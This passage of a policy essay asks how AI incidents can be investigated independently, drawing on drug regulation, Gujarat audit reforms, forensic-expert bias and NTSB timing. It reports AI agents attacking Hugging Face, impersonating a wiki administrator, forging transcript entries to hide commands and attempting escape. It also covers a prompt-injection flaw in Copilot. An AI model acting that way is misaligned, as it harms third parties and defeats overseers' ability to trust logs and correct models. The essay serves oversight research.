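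Some evidence supports the critics. Daniel Carpenter and colleagues reported in 2008 that drugs the FDA approved shortly before a deadline were more likely than others to have safety problems later. FDA staff disputed some of the data, but the study of 222 medicines that Kim cites also linked approval near the deadline to later safety events. In addition, Congress at first let the FDA spend the fees only on reviewing new drugs, and did not fully lift the limits on using them to monitor drugs already on sale until 2007. So for years the companies' money paid for faster approvals, while the search for side effects had to compete for public funds.

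These findings show that the conditions attached to the money can do harm, but not that regulators are lenient to those who pay. An applicant owes the fee whether or not the FDA approves its drug, so a rejection doesn't cost the agency that payment. Ernst Berndt and colleagues found in 2005 that the share of new drugs later withdrawn for safety reasons had not changed significantly since the fees began. Rosiglitazone is also evidence against the charge of leniency, because the European agency depends more on fees than the FDA does, yet Europe removed the drug while the United States only restricted it. One drug can't settle the matter, but there is better evidence that regulators rush decisions than that fees make them favor applicants.

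An AI agency could use fees from developers to pay competitive salaries, as long as the law set the amount and let the agency spend it on investigations. This would be riskier than it is for drugs because there are few AI developers. Hundreds of companies pay drug regulators, so no single company provides much of the budget. If six developers paid most of an AI agency's costs, each would have far more influence when lawmakers decided whether to renew the fee.

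### What carries over to AI

The duty to pass on reports would transfer easily to AI developers. A drug company must pass on a doctor's report even if it thinks the drug didn't cause the harm. An AI developer could likewise be required to forward every report of serious harm from a customer, employee or outside researcher, and an agency would decide which ones counted as incidents. The agency would also need inspectors, since Roche's unread reports had come in through a service for patients and not through its drug safety department. Inspectors could look through customer complaints and security alerts that the AI developer's staff had dismissed.

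Adjudication could improve judgments of severity. Staff could remove the names of the developer and the model from an incident's records and give them to two reviewers, who would classify the incident separately. The agency would then publish how often its reviewers agreed. This would be stricter than the checks in the Agent Incident Registry, where the second reviewer could see the first one's labels. Removing names would work best for the many incidents that never make the news, because people in the field would recognise a well-publicised one, such as the Hugging Face hack, even without the names.

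The RECORD figures are also a reason for caution about relying on adjudication for a single case. Experienced physicians disagreed about one death in five, but this did little damage because the trial compared thousands of patients. An inquiry into one AI incident has no second group to balance the errors. If two reviewers disagree about whether an agent deceived its developer, the agency should publish the disagreement, because it can't be averaged out over many cases.

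Reports of common AI incidents, such as deleted files and leaked passwords, are suitable for pooling. An agency could even do better than the FDA at calculating how often incidents happen, because developers can count the sessions in which their agents caused no trouble, whereas drug regulators seldom know how many people took a medicine without harm. But AI models change much faster than drugs, which keep the same formula for decades. Reports from 2010 still apply to the pill on sale today, but a developer may replace a model within months, before there are enough reports to reveal a pattern.

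Pooling reports can't help with an incident that has no precedent. No reporting ratio would have explained why hundreds of agents worked together to attack Hugging Face. But investigators of such an event can adapt another test from drug safety, which checks whether the harm stops when the patient stops taking the drug and returns when the patient restarts it. Doctors can rarely give a patient a suspect drug again, but AI investigators can run the same model many times with and without a suspected cause, as Wang and colleagues did in their replications. They can then gather statistics on a single incident, provided that the developer has kept the model and lets them run it.

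The largest difference is that people outside a drug company also have evidence of harm. An injured patient or his doctor can write directly to the regulator. Only about 5% of American reports arrive this way, but a company that hides a report can't be sure that the regulator won't hear of the case anyway. When an AI agent misbehaves inside its developer's network, there may be no outside witness. Splitting the work for AI would therefore require a second copy of the evidence. Developers could send encrypted logs to an outside custodian as their agents run, and the agency could open them after an incident. The copies would be expensive to store and attractive to thieves, so the rule might cover only the riskiest work, such as tests of hacking ability with the safeguards switched off.

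## Does being paid or chosen by the investigated party change the findings?

Unlike the physicians who reviewed GSK's rosiglitazone trial, people who investigate AI incidents nearly always know whose product they are judging. Researchers in economics, psychology and medicine have found that when investigators know which answer the client would like, their findings tend to favour the client, though by very different amounts across the three fields.

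### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

In 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat began requiring certain heavily polluting factories to hire a private auditor every year. The auditor visited three times, measured pollutants in the plant's air and water, and reported to the state regulator. Auditors had to renew their certificates every two years and could lose them for filing a false report, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. But the plant chose and paid its auditor. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000, so some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

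Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test an alternative at 473 plants over two years. They picked about half the plants at random for a reformed system with four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, whatever the report said.
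- Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, the more accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

The other plants kept the old system. Near the end of the second year, the engineers also repeated readings at some of those plants, so the researchers could compare the auditors' reports with an independent measurement.

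Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for airborne particles, while the engineers found that 59% did. Almost three-quarters of the auditors' readings fell in a narrow band just below the limit, compared with 19% of the engineers' readings. The auditors seem to have invented numbers low enough to pass and high enough to be believable. Plants knew when the auditor was coming and could have run their filters that day, which may account for part of the gap. But plants in the reformed system had the same notice, and their auditors reported far more breaches.

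Across all pollutants, the reforms cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Audit firms that worked under both systems at the same time reported more breaches at plants under the reforms than at the others, so the improvement came from the new terms of work, not from finding more honest auditors. The plants responded by polluting less. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a case study from the economists' own research network, puts the fall in emissions at 28%, mostly at the dirtiest plants. In 2015 Gujarat extended random assignment and fixed fees to the whole state.

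### What a clean report was worth

A regulator who reads that a plant is within the limit needs to know how likely the report is to be wrong. Out of every 100 readings, let b be the number that truly break the limit and r the number that the auditors report as breaking it. If every reported breach is real, then

chance that a "compliant" reading hides a breach = (b − r) ÷ (100 − r).

For airborne particles under the old system, 59 of every 100 readings should have shown a breach, but auditors reported only 7. That leaves 52 hidden breaches among the 93 clean readings, or 56%. Without the report, a regulator would have put the chance of a breach at 59%, so a clean reading provided almost no information.

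Duflo and colleagues' results allow the same calculation for the reformed audits if all eight pollutants are combined.

| Per 100 readings | Particles, old system | All pollutants, old system | All pollutants, reformed system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truly over the limit | 59 | 44.3 | 38.5 |
| Reported over the limit | 7 | 15.5 | 33.1 |
| Reported within the limit | 93 | 84.5 | 66.9 |
| Hidden breaches | 52 | 28.8 | 5.4 |
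| Chance that a "compliant" reading hides a breach | 56% | 34% | 8% |

The calculation assumes that the engineers' readings are correct and that the re-checked plants are typical. The second assumption is doubtful because the researchers gave priority to plants whose auditors also worked in the reformed system when they chose which old-system plants to re-check.

The 8% is also too low, because the calculation assumes that auditors never report a breach at a clean plant. For air pollutants, the reformed auditors reported slightly more breaches than the engineers found. Those extra reports, whether false alarms or real changes between visits, offset some of the unreported breaches in the total. For water pollutants alone, the chance that a clean reading was wrong fell from about 34% to 16%.

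### Experts who believed they were on a side

Many of Gujarat's auditors seem to have skipped the work. For AI, it matters more whether professionals who do the work carefully still read the evidence in their client's favour. Murrie, Boccaccini and colleagues tested this in *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?* (2013). They paid 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to score the files of sex offenders for a legal case that the experts believed was real. A lawyer spent about 15 minutes with them, telling some that he worked for the prosecution and others that he worked for the defence. Both groups then scored the same offenders on two standard tests.

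Pacific Standard's *Bias in the Court* reports that experts who believed they were working for the prosecution gave scores about three points higher on average than defence experts did on the Psychopathy Checklist, which runs from 0 to 40. When the researchers paired every prosecution expert with every defence expert, as a trial might, the prosecution's score was more than six points higher in 29% of the pairs. Normal disagreement between scorers would produce a gap that large, in that direction, less than 3% of the time. The gap was smaller on the Static-99, a second test that leaves less to the scorer's judgment. Nobody in the study worked for a neutral court, so the results can't show whether the prosecution's experts scored too high or the defence's too low.

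UVA Health's *Bias in the Courtroom* notes that some experts showed no sign of the bias. But when the researchers later sent the participants their scores, most thought other kinds of experts were the vulnerable ones. Public employees suspected private practitioners, and older experts suspected younger ones.

A German experiment found a weaker effect. In *The analysis of competing hypotheses and expert witness testimony*, Otzipka and Volbert (2026) asked 159 psychologists and psychology students to assess a child's ambiguous allegation of sexual abuse. Each received a letter of instruction from the defence, the child's lawyer or the court. Ratings of the allegation's credibility did not differ significantly between the three groups. However, participants working for the defence were more likely than those working for the child's lawyer to pick evidence against the allegation as the most important.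 Half the participants used a structured method, comparing every piece of evidence with every explanation, but this made no significant difference.

The difference in emphasis was small and only just statistically significant. Each letter also argued its sender's case, so the participants may have responded to the argument rather than to the client. Still, the result suggests that a client may affect an expert's emphasis even when the verdict stays the same.

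### Company money and drug trials

Medicine has the most data on paid research. In 2017 the Cochrane Collaboration, which publishes systematic reviews of medical evidence, updated its review of industry sponsorship. According to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*, the review covered 75 studies that together compared more than 8,000 trials. Trials sponsored by the manufacturer were 27% more likely than others to report that a drug or device worked, and 34% more likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion.

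The evidence on harms is less certain. An earlier version of the review found that sponsored trials were less likely to find harms (*How Basic Scientists Help the Pharmaceutical Industry Market Drugs*), but the 2017 update could not confirm this.

The sponsored trials did about as well as the others on the usual measures of quality, and they were better at keeping patients and doctors unaware of who was getting which treatment. The difference in findings must therefore come from something those measures miss, such as the choice of what to compare with the company's drug. A new medicine will look good beside a weak dose of an old one, even if everyone running the trial is scrupulous.

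Unlike the auditors' terms in Gujarat, sponsorship was not randomly assigned, so part of the difference may arise because companies fund trials of drugs they expect to work, rather than from bias. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* found that results favoured the sponsor in 92% of trials funded by industry alone and 80% of those with mixed funding. The 12-point gap is consistent with bias, but the high figures in both groups suggest that companies are also good at choosing what to test.

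Some reviews find no significant link between funding and conclusions. One example is *Association between funding source, methodological quality and research outcomes*, which covered 67 trials of infant formula with added bacteria or fibre. But 80% of its industry-funded trials were positive, against 64% of the 11 trials with other declared funding. With so few trials in the second group, the reviewers could easily have missed a real difference.

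### How the bias gets in

A client that sets the scope of an investigation can limit its findings even when the investigator is honest. For instance, OpenAI excluded the training of its agents from METR and Redwood's inquiry.

Unclear evidence gives an investigator room to favour the client without saying anything false. *Adversarial Allegiance Appears Evident in Static-99R Score Reporting and Interpretation* describes how experts present the risk that a sex offender will offend again. Defence experts preferred to quote five-year reoffending rates, while prosecution experts preferred ten-year rates, which are higher but equally correct. Experts employed by the state tended to report as prosecution experts did, so a public salary did not make them neutral. An investigator of the Hugging Face hack could similarly choose to stress the attackers' interest in the scoring program or their interest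 in solutions.

The hope of repeat business can sway auditors through market competition as well as individual greed. A factory in Gujarat could look for an auditor known to be lenient, so honest auditors risked losing customers even if no plant asked for a false reading. Kalkar and colleagues see the same problem in the credit ratings that preceded the 2008 financial crisis. A bank that could not get the top rating for its mortgage securities from one agency could go to another.

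Honesty would stop an auditor from inventing a reading, but it would not restore a question that the client had excluded. It also does little about motivated interpretation, because the investigator sincerely believes the result. Forensic experts often say they can correct their own bias through willpower and introspection, but they see more bias in their colleagues than in themselves, according to *Improving Criminal Responsibility Determinations Using Structured Professional Judgment*. Honesty only partly prevents the kind of self-censorship that METR's researchers admitted to, because an investigator may soften a sentence when keeping the company's cooperation really would protect more people than one harsh report.

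Honest experts can also produce a slanted result if the client picks among them. Neal (2016), in *Are Forensic Experts Already Biased before Adversarial Legal Parties Hire Them?*, surveyed 206 forensic psychologists about death penalty cases. Eighteen would accept work from the defence but not from the prosecution, and they opposed the death penalty more strongly than the 140 who would work for anyone. None would work for the prosecution but refuse the defence. A developer could similarly choose an evaluator who already believed that most alarming AI behaviour had an innocent explanation, and the evaluator would not have to change any opinion to reach a favourable finding.

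### Why disclosing a conflict can backfire

Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) found in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* that declaring a conflict of interest, the usual response to one, can make matters worse. They asked volunteers to guess the value of the coins in a jar after a brief look from a distance. An adviser who could examine the jar closely gave each volunteer a suggestion. Some advisers earned more if the volunteer's guess was accurate, and others earned more if it was high.

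Advisers with no conflict suggested about $16 on average. Those with a conflict suggested about $20 if the volunteer did not know about it, and about $24 if the volunteer knew. The warned volunteers discounted the advice, but by too little, and their guesses were slightly higher than those of unwarned volunteers. Advisers who have declared a conflict may feel free to exaggerate because the listener has been warned, or exaggerate to make up for the discount.

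Students guessing at coins are in a very different position from safety researchers with reputations to protect. But readers of an incident report would have the same difficulty as the volunteers. Someone who learns that METR depends on good relations with developers can't know whether to assume the danger is 5% or 50% greater than METR reports.

Disclosure is more useful to someone who can act on it. A regulator that learns of a conflict before an inquiry starts can appoint another investigator. Disclosure may also discourage people from taking on conflicts. In experiments that Sah and Loewenstein published in 2014, advisers who could turn down a conflict of interest did so more often if they would otherwise have had to disclose it.

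### When the accuser has a stake

People who report AI incidents have interests too. In October 2026 a security start-up called Cathedral said its AI agents had broken into Anthropic's business systems through another company's software in under 12 hours, and had reached salary records and internal messages. As eSecurity Planet reported in *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems*, Anthropic confirmed a limited intrusion that exposed some customers' contact and account details. It said the intruders had not reached model weights, source code or conversations, and that Cathedral had overstated the risk and broken the rules of Anthropic's bug bounty program. Cathedral said it had followed research standards.

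Cathedral, a start-up, could gain customers by showing that it can get into a famous company, and Anthropic, which was preparing to go public, had an incentive to describe the damage as small. Yet both agreed that the break-in had happened, and disagreed only about how serious it was and whether Cathedral had behaved properly. Cathedral's records should show what its agents opened, and Anthropic's should show what else the accounts involved could have reached. A neutral examiner with both sets of logs could probably determine how serious the break-in was without deciding which company was more trustworthy.

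The Agent Incident Registry has a less obvious conflict of interest. Kumar and colleagues declare that their employer sells products for securing AI agents, and that this could affect which incidents they collected and how they labelled them. A longer and more frightening list would presumably help sales. The researchers had planned a way for people to request corrections independently of the employer, but it was not running when they finished the dataset.

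Their choices don't suggest they were trying to frighten customers. They counted the Copilot email flaw as a demonstration even though the researchers who described it had called it a "real-world" exploit. They also tested how much their most debatable labels mattered. Of the records where an agent had acted, 33% involved real harm. That figure fell to 27% when every dispute over the AI's role was settled in the way that lowered it most, and rose to 42% when every dispute was settled in the way that raised it most. This kind of test is much more useful to a reader than the declaration alone because it shows how far, at most, biased labelling of the AI's role could have moved the figure, though it can't show which incidents the curators never found.

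The registry also shows how much accusers shape the public record. Security researchers and other outsiders who reported flaws or staged demonstrations supplied 285 of its 487 records, and only five of those involved real harm. Researchers aim to find flaws before criminals do, so the low number is no criticism of them. But a reader who counts their reports as attacks will greatly overestimate the damage agents have done.

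Litigants have a more direct stake. Someone suing a developer will hire an expert who blames the AI system, and Murrie and colleagues' experiment gives no reason to think the accuser's experts are less biased than those hired by the accused. A rival developer could also gain from a finding that blames the system, as Google did after the report on Microsoft.

Researchers who invent a test have a reason to find that it works, even apart from the donations that alarming results attract. *Is There an Allegiance Effect for Assessment Instruments?* (2008) compared studies of three tests that predict whether offenders will reoffend. The correlation between predictions and outcomes was 0.37 when the tests' authors did the study and 0.28 when independent researchers did. That gap did not require anyone to pay the authors. An evaluator who has spent years building a test for deception should therefore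 have someone else run it when the findings about a real incident depend on the result.

A biased accuser is usually easier to catch than a biased company, because the company can use its own logs to rebut a false accusation, while an accuser seldom has the logs to disprove a false denial. A verifier should examine both sides' interests, but in most AI incidents the company's account needs more checking.

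### Comparing the remedies

Each of the common remedies deals with a different source of bias.

| Remedy | What it prevents | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Random assignment | A company choosing a lenient investigator | The company may still limit the scope or the evidence |
| Pooled levy | An investigator depending on one client's fee | Lenient investigators still get the work if companies do the choosing |
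| Fixed terms | Dismissal after an unwelcome finding, and overlong relationships | The investigator may want the next appointment |
| Ban on selling advice | Leniency in the hope of consulting work | The investigator may still want to keep the investigation contract |
| Re-checks | Careless or invented findings | A second team may share the first team's assumptions |

The Gujarat experiment is good evidence that a combination of these works, but Duflo and colleagues tested their four reforms as a package, so they can't say how much each contributed. Two other comparisons give some clues. Reported pollution at the reformed plants jumped when the bonuses for accuracy began, and auditors under the old system reported more accurately after engineers had recently re-checked one of their plants. Neither comparison was randomized, so this evidence is weaker than the main result.

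Fixed terms are not enough to prevent false reports. Under the old system, firms had to give up a plant after three years, but they still filed false reports because a reputation for leniency would help them win the next plant. Short terms also make complicated work harder, since each new investigator has to learn the client's systems from the beginning. An evaluator who needed months to understand a developer's training records would be of little use if the rules required a replacement every year.

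Who chooses the investigator probably matters more than who pays. Britain's financial regulator can order a bank to undergo an expert review at the bank's expense, and can pick the expert itself. When it does both, the bank pays but cannot look for a lenient reviewer. If companies paid into a pooled fund but each still chose its own investigator, investigators could still compete for work by being lenient.

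Kalkar and colleagues propose combining several remedies for independent verification organisations. Companies would pay a compulsory fee into a fund, and a separately governed administrator would choose and pay the evaluators. Part of the money would go into a reserve for incidents and repeat tests, which neither the companies nor the original evaluators could block. For incident investigation, this reserve is the most valuable part of the plan, because nobody would have to negotiate a budget with the developer while its agents' records were disappearing. Kalkar and colleagues work for organisations in the AI evaluation business, which could gain from a compulsory fund. This is a reason to check their argument, though the evidence from Gujarat supports the main idea.

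They would also forbid evaluators to sell repairs or advice to the companies they assess. Since 2002, American law has similarly forbidden financial auditors to sell some services to the companies they audit. A firm that investigates a breach and then sells the repairs has a reason to find problems it knows how to fix. Under a strict ban, OpenAI would have needed one firm to check its findings and another to suggest improvements. A second group would then have needed access to sensitive records, which is a real drawback during an emergency. The rule could allow emergency repairs and forbid any later contract for a year or two.

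### From factory chimneys to AI incidents

The 80% fall in false reports is a poor guide to what the same reforms would achieve for AI. Many auditors in Gujarat were charging too little to do the job, so the reforms had a lot of fabrication to remove. METR's researchers clearly did the work at OpenAI, and a famous incident attracts critics who will look for mistakes. The experiments on forensic experts are a closer match because they involved trained people interpreting complicated files. They suggest that distortion in an AI inquiry will usually be in emphasis and interpretation, which is harder to notice and correct than a false number.

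Random assignment needs enough interchangeable investigators to choose from. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the trial, far more than the number of organisations that can investigate a frontier model. An AI agency could still draw at random from a shortlist after removing anyone with a serious conflict, but if only three names were left, the developer would have a good idea of whose favour to seek in advance. Assigning each developer an investigator for several years, before any incident occurs, would at least prevent the developer from choosing one to suit the incident.

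The greatest difficulty is that nobody can measure the cause of an agent's behaviour as a number, so a second investigation cannot check the first by comparing figures, as re-checks did in Gujarat. If two teams read the same transcripts and disagree about whether an agent meant to deceive its developer, the disagreement does not show which team is wrong. Paying investigators when their findings match the second team's would encourage them to guess what that team was likely to say.

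Some parts of an AI incident can be re-checked almost as easily as a pollution reading. A second team can count the affected accounts, search the logs for missing records, or draw its own sample of transcripts. To test judgments about causes, an oversight body could use an idea that Kalkar and colleagues take from forensic laboratories, where supervisors mix test cases into ordinary work without telling the staff. It could stage incidents with known causes, as Wang and colleagues did in their replications, and mix the records in with real ones. It would then learn how often each investigator found the right cause, and whether the answer changed with the developer named in the file. This would work for deleted databases and leaked passwords, but no one could secretly stage an attack by hundreds of agents. For an incident of that size, the best check available is a second team that works from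 the same records and is paid by someone else.

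## Can outsiders be competent and quick enough?

An outside team can check a developer's investigation only if it understands the evidence and finishes while the answer still matters. Defenders of self-investigation doubt that outsiders can do either, because a developer's engineers know the system and can start at once, while an outsider spends the first weeks learning what the files mean. Supporters of outside inquiries reply that outsiders lack only access and staff, and that governments could provide both.

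### Skill or access?

A lack of skill and a lack of access are hard to tell apart from the outside because both produce a thin report. An agency that lacks skill needs better pay, training or experts on loan, while one that lacks access needs a legal right to the records.

METR's inquiry at OpenAI is a rough test, since the same three people worked on it throughout. They could draw much firmer conclusions after their third visit than after their first. They had learned something about the material by then, but the main change was that OpenAI had given them about four times as many transcripts.

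Outsiders have also found faults that a developer's own staff had missed. METR's *Updates* lists two exercises in 2026, one at Anthropic and one at OpenAI, in which outside researchers spent three weeks attacking each company's systems for monitoring its AI agents. They found new vulnerabilities both times. Searching for vulnerabilities in a working system differs from reconstructing an incident, but it requires much of the same knowledge.

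Even skilled outsiders need a developer's staff to tell them some facts. A researcher at OpenAI mentioned to METR's team that the company had trained its agents to collaborate with other agents in certain cases, which nobody would have learned from the transcripts alone. This training could explain why the agents took orders from strangers on a message board, but Wijk and colleagues could not pursue that explanation because training was outside their scope. The example gives investigators a good reason to question a developer's staff, but a weaker reason to leave the whole inquiry to them.

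The developer's advantage over outsiders is smallest on the hardest question, why a model misbehaved. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* describes "model forensics" as a field that is still growing, and OpenAI itself could only guess why GPT-4o had become sycophantic. Insiders know far more about how they trained a model, but they are also still learning how to connect that training to a particular act.

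Anthropic has conceded that access accounts for part of the difference. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), it announced that it had begun giving a METR team access like an employee's, saying it wanted to close the gap between evaluators' understanding of a developer's systems and the developer's own.

### How fast are the insiders?

Only the developer can stop an attack in progress. Hugging Face counted about 17,600 actions by the agents against it in two and a half days, The Decoder reported. No outside investigator could have arrived in time. But OpenAI did not stop the attack either. It took at least a week after the agents first misbehaved to discover that its own models were responsible, and by then Hugging Face had contacted the FBI.

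A company can also find out about an incident quickly and tell nobody. In May 2026 OpenAI's agents took over an old German-language wiki and used it as a message board. Some impersonated its administrator with an account whose name contained a Cyrillic letter that looks like a Latin "e". The public learned of this in early September. Moody (2026) wrote in *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"* that OpenAI seemed to have known for many months.

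The outsiders did not delay the full account of the Hugging Face hack. METR's team arrived on 29 July and published on 26 August, the same day as OpenAI. OpenAI was still ahead overall, because it had announced the basic facts five weeks earlier and its report covered a longer period. But its lead was in the first days, when someone had to contain the damage and warn others, and it was only slightly ahead in explaining what had happened.

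### What the Washington collision shows about timing

On 29 January 2025, an army helicopter and a passenger jet collided near Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport, killing all 67 people on board. The NTSB took a year to finish its investigation but released its first findings sooner. The dates in this table come from the NTSB's *Annual Report to Congress 2025*.

| When | What the NTSB did | Equivalent for an AI incident |
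|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Issued urgent safety recommendations | Warn other developers how the agents got out |
| Summer 2025 | Questioned witnesses in public for 33 hours over three days | Publish the sequence of events and question the developer's staff |
| January 2026 | Voted on the causes at a public meeting | Explain what in the training, task or safeguards caused the behaviour |

The March recommendations concerned a helicopter route that crossed the path of aircraft landing on one of the airport's runways. Investigators had calculated that a helicopter at the highest altitude the route allowed could pass about 75 feet (23 metres) below a landing plane. That was dangerous regardless of who had made a mistake on the night of the collision. The NTSB could therefore recommend closing the route before it knew why the crew had flown where they did, and the transport secretary acted on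 the recommendation immediately.

Investigators in any field can publish a finding early if nothing they might learn later would change what people should do about it. In the July hack, the discovery that supposedly isolated agents could exchange messages through a shared software store met this standard. Any developer with a similar store should have checked it that day, whatever the agents' motive. The motive itself did not meet the standard, since the first public account of it turned out to be wrong. An interim report in early August should have kept to the route of the attack and left the motive open.

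The drawback of releasing findings in stages is that people remember the first version. An interim report can limit the damage by marking which statements are settled and which might change, though newspapers may still leave out that distinction.

The final stage is still slow. METR estimated in July that a full inquiry into an AI incident would take weeks or months, and the NTSB often takes longer. It took 17 months to investigate the panel that blew out of an Alaska Airlines jet in January 2024, and almost 20 to investigate the container ship that brought down a Baltimore bridge that March. AI developers replace their models faster than that. METR reviewed Anthropic's risk report on Claude Opus 4.6 in March 2026 and published its evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5 in September. A year-long inquiry into Opus 4.6 that began in March would have ended after Anthropic had replaced the model.

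Such a report would still be useful if the cause outlasted the model, as it may have. OpenAI's unreleased research model was never meant for customers, but Wijk and colleagues point out that such a model can influence later ones indirectly, for example by generating their training data. They were not allowed to investigate whether this one would have. When an air accident report is late, investigators publish an update on each anniversary of the accident. For AI incidents, the natural time for an update is the release of the next model, when customers need to know whether it has inherited the suspected fault.

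### Staff, pay and computing power

The NTSB is a small agency. Its *Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request* (2026) lists an annual budget of $145 million and 416 employees at the end of September 2025, down from 445 a year earlier after retirements and a federal hiring freeze. Its staff include engineers, chemists, metallurgists and specialists in human performance. By its latest count, it takes on more than 1,300 new domestic cases a year and about 450 foreign ones. In 2025 it adopted 1,436 investigative reports, 18% more than the year before. It can manage this because most of its cases are minor and manufacturers' engineers do much of the technical work as parties to the investigations.

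An AI agency the size of the NTSB would also have to pay for computing, a cost the NTSB doesn't have. The NTSB's budget is about $350,000 per employee, which covers salaries, offices, travel and laboratories. METR's team used about $400,000 of computing credits on the Hugging Face inquiry alone. If Congress funded the investigators but not their computing, they would have to ask the developer for it, as METR did.

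Governments already employ some of the right people. Britain's AI Security Institute, which started in 2023 with £100 million, had more than 100 technical staff by 2025 and advertised research posts at up to £145,000 a year, which is high for a British official but low by the standards of frontier developers. The institute's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* describes work close to what an incident inquiry requires. Its researchers systematically analysed 6,390 transcripts of AI agents under test, many of them as long as dozens of printed pages, looking for faulty tools, refusals and characteristic ways the models failed. The institute had every record because it ran the tests itself. The study is therefore evidence of skill, but it doesn't show how the institute would fare with a developer that withheld half the files.

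The American institute has had much less money. Congress set aside up to $10 million for it in 2024, about 7% of the NTSB's budget. It is now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and bills in Congress would give it more duties. METR's recent fundraising, partly intended for incident investigations, suggests that donors can pay for a capable team faster than legislators have, though donors can't give that team subpoena power.

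### The evidence an inquiry needs

In August 2025, Ezell and colleagues listed the evidence an investigator would need to explain an incident involving an AI agent. The table groups this evidence by what it can show and how an investigator might lose it.

| Evidence | What it can show | How it disappears |
|---|---|---|
| Activity logs: instructions, written reasoning, actions, times | What the agent saw, planned and did | The company deletes them on schedule, or an agent alters them |
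| System documentation: training methods, changes between versions, surrounding software | Whether a recent update introduced the fault | Staff never wrote it down |
| Tool records: permissions, errors, the state of each tool before and after | Whether the agent had more access than its task required | A customer or another company holds them |
| The model itself, with its settings | Whether the behaviour recurs when conditions change | The developer updates or withdraws the model |

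The email flaw in Microsoft's Copilot assistant shows why the public record is not enough. Ezell and colleagues note that Copilot may have failed to tell the instructions hidden in the email apart from its user's requests, or may have recognised them as malicious and followed them anyway. Better labelling of untrusted text might solve the first problem but not the second. The model's written reasoning could help settle which happened, although models do not always write down the reasoning that determined their actions.

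### Logs that expire and models that vanish

Most of this evidence is kept only briefly. Ezell and colleagues reported that Anthropic kept customers' inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years when it detected a breach of its usage policies. Anthropic and OpenAI also let approved customers choose to have nothing stored. METR's third visit to OpenAI, when the team received the fuller set of transcripts, began 33 days after the attack on Hugging Face ended. OpenAI was testing its own models, so no customer's deletion schedule applied. Under a 30-day limit, the last of those transcripts would have been deleted three days before the visit.

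The records that survived had other defects. They showed roughly when each agent started and stopped but not when it took each action, and OpenAI said it lacked the time and computing power to recover that information. METR's team estimated the times and checked its method against 20 exact ones that OpenAI did retrieve. Some agents had also learned to make the transcript show a different command from the one they had run. Wijk and colleagues found such false entries in about 7% of the transcripts. The ones they found were all small experiments and easy to spot, but a more skilful forgery might have gone undetected. OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July, after agents had gained administrator control of the computers that ran it, so the team could not rule out late changes to it.

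Ezell and colleagues recommend that developers store complete logs for an initial period, extend it when an incident needs further investigation, and keep logs longer from the start where agents do risky work, such as handling someone's money. The extension would be more reliable if it were automatic. A security alert or a customer's complaint should freeze the relevant logs immediately, because they may be gone by the time anyone decides whether the event was serious. Customers who want nothing stored, such as hospitals and law firms, often have good reasons. For them, a developer could keep a list of the tools an agent used and discard the text, which would at least establish whether the agent or a person had deleted a file.

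Preserving the model is just as important. OpenAI encrypted its research model after the July attack, which kept a dangerous system out of use while still allowing an investigator with legal powers to have it unlocked under supervision. Deleting the model would have been equally safe, but it would have ended the inquiry into causes.

Even with the same model, investigators can seldom repeat a run exactly. A language model picks each word partly at random. Investigators can record the setting that controls how random the choice is and the number that starts the random sequence, but tiny rounding differences between computers can still send a long run in another direction. The websites and other agents involved will have changed too. So investigators have to repeat the task many times and count. If a model misbehaves in a fraction p of runs, the chance of seeing it at least once in n runs is

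P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

Anthropic reported a 1.5% rate of escape attempts for Opus 5.5. At that rate, ten repeats would have only a 14% chance of showing one, and investigators would need about 200 for a 95% chance. An outsider whom the developer allows a dozen repeats may therefore report in good faith that the behaviour did not recur.

### AI as the investigator's assistant

Reading millions of words of transcripts takes too long without AI, and METR's team had to rely on the same OpenAI model that had joined the attack. The first difficulty was that the safety filters that stop the public from using the model for hacking also interfered with the team's investigation of hacking, until OpenAI switched them off for the team. Any agency that rented a commercial model would need its supplier to do the same, and the supplier might be the company under investigation. An agency should therefore have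 its own models, tested before an incident and already cleared to read dangerous material.

Outside investigators who use an AI assistant would also need to know how much it misses. They could plant known episodes of deception in a set of transcripts and see how many the AI found. If it found 40 of 50 planted episodes and reported 120 real ones, the true number would be about 150. This estimate depends on the planted episodes being as hard to spot as the real ones, and on the AI not raising false alarms. Even so, the investigators would be better placed than METR's team, which suspected that its analyst was too charitable but could not say by how much.

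Wijk and colleagues believe a competent person with enough time would have avoided most of the AI's errors. This fits well with staged findings, in which AI can find the likely passages within days for an interim report and people can read the ones that matter before the final report assigns a cause.

### Which incidents deserve an outside inquiry?

METR's assessment of Anthropic's research took about 27 weeks of one person's work. An agency with 30 investigators, each working 45 weeks a year, could complete about 50 inquiries of that size annually. With 20,000 incidents to choose from, it would examine one in 400, so it needs a triage rule for deciding which cases to investigate.

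American law sets the NTSB's threshold for investigation by type of transport. The agency investigates every civil aviation accident, but it investigates a freight train accident only if someone dies or the property damage is significant, and it selects only a few road crashes. It can also investigate minor accidents that keep recurring. Even with these limits, it has too few staff to do all the investigations the law requires. In its annual report for 2025, the list of rail and pipeline accidents that it was required to investigate and did not fills 20 pages, mostly freight train accidents in which nobody died. If legislators set the threshold for AI incidents without considering the number of investigators, many required investigations will not be done.

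A threshold based only on damage would also exclude the wrong cases. Whitford (2026), in *Autonomous hacks show gap in US frontier AI risk response*, identified the difficulty in August: American lawmakers had no settled way to deal with serious incidents in testing and training that pose no imminent catastrophic risk. The Hugging Face hack killed nobody. It was important because of what the agents had been able and willing to do. A better rule would require an outside inquiry when any of these is true:

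- someone has died or suffered serious injury, or the damage exceeds a fixed sum;
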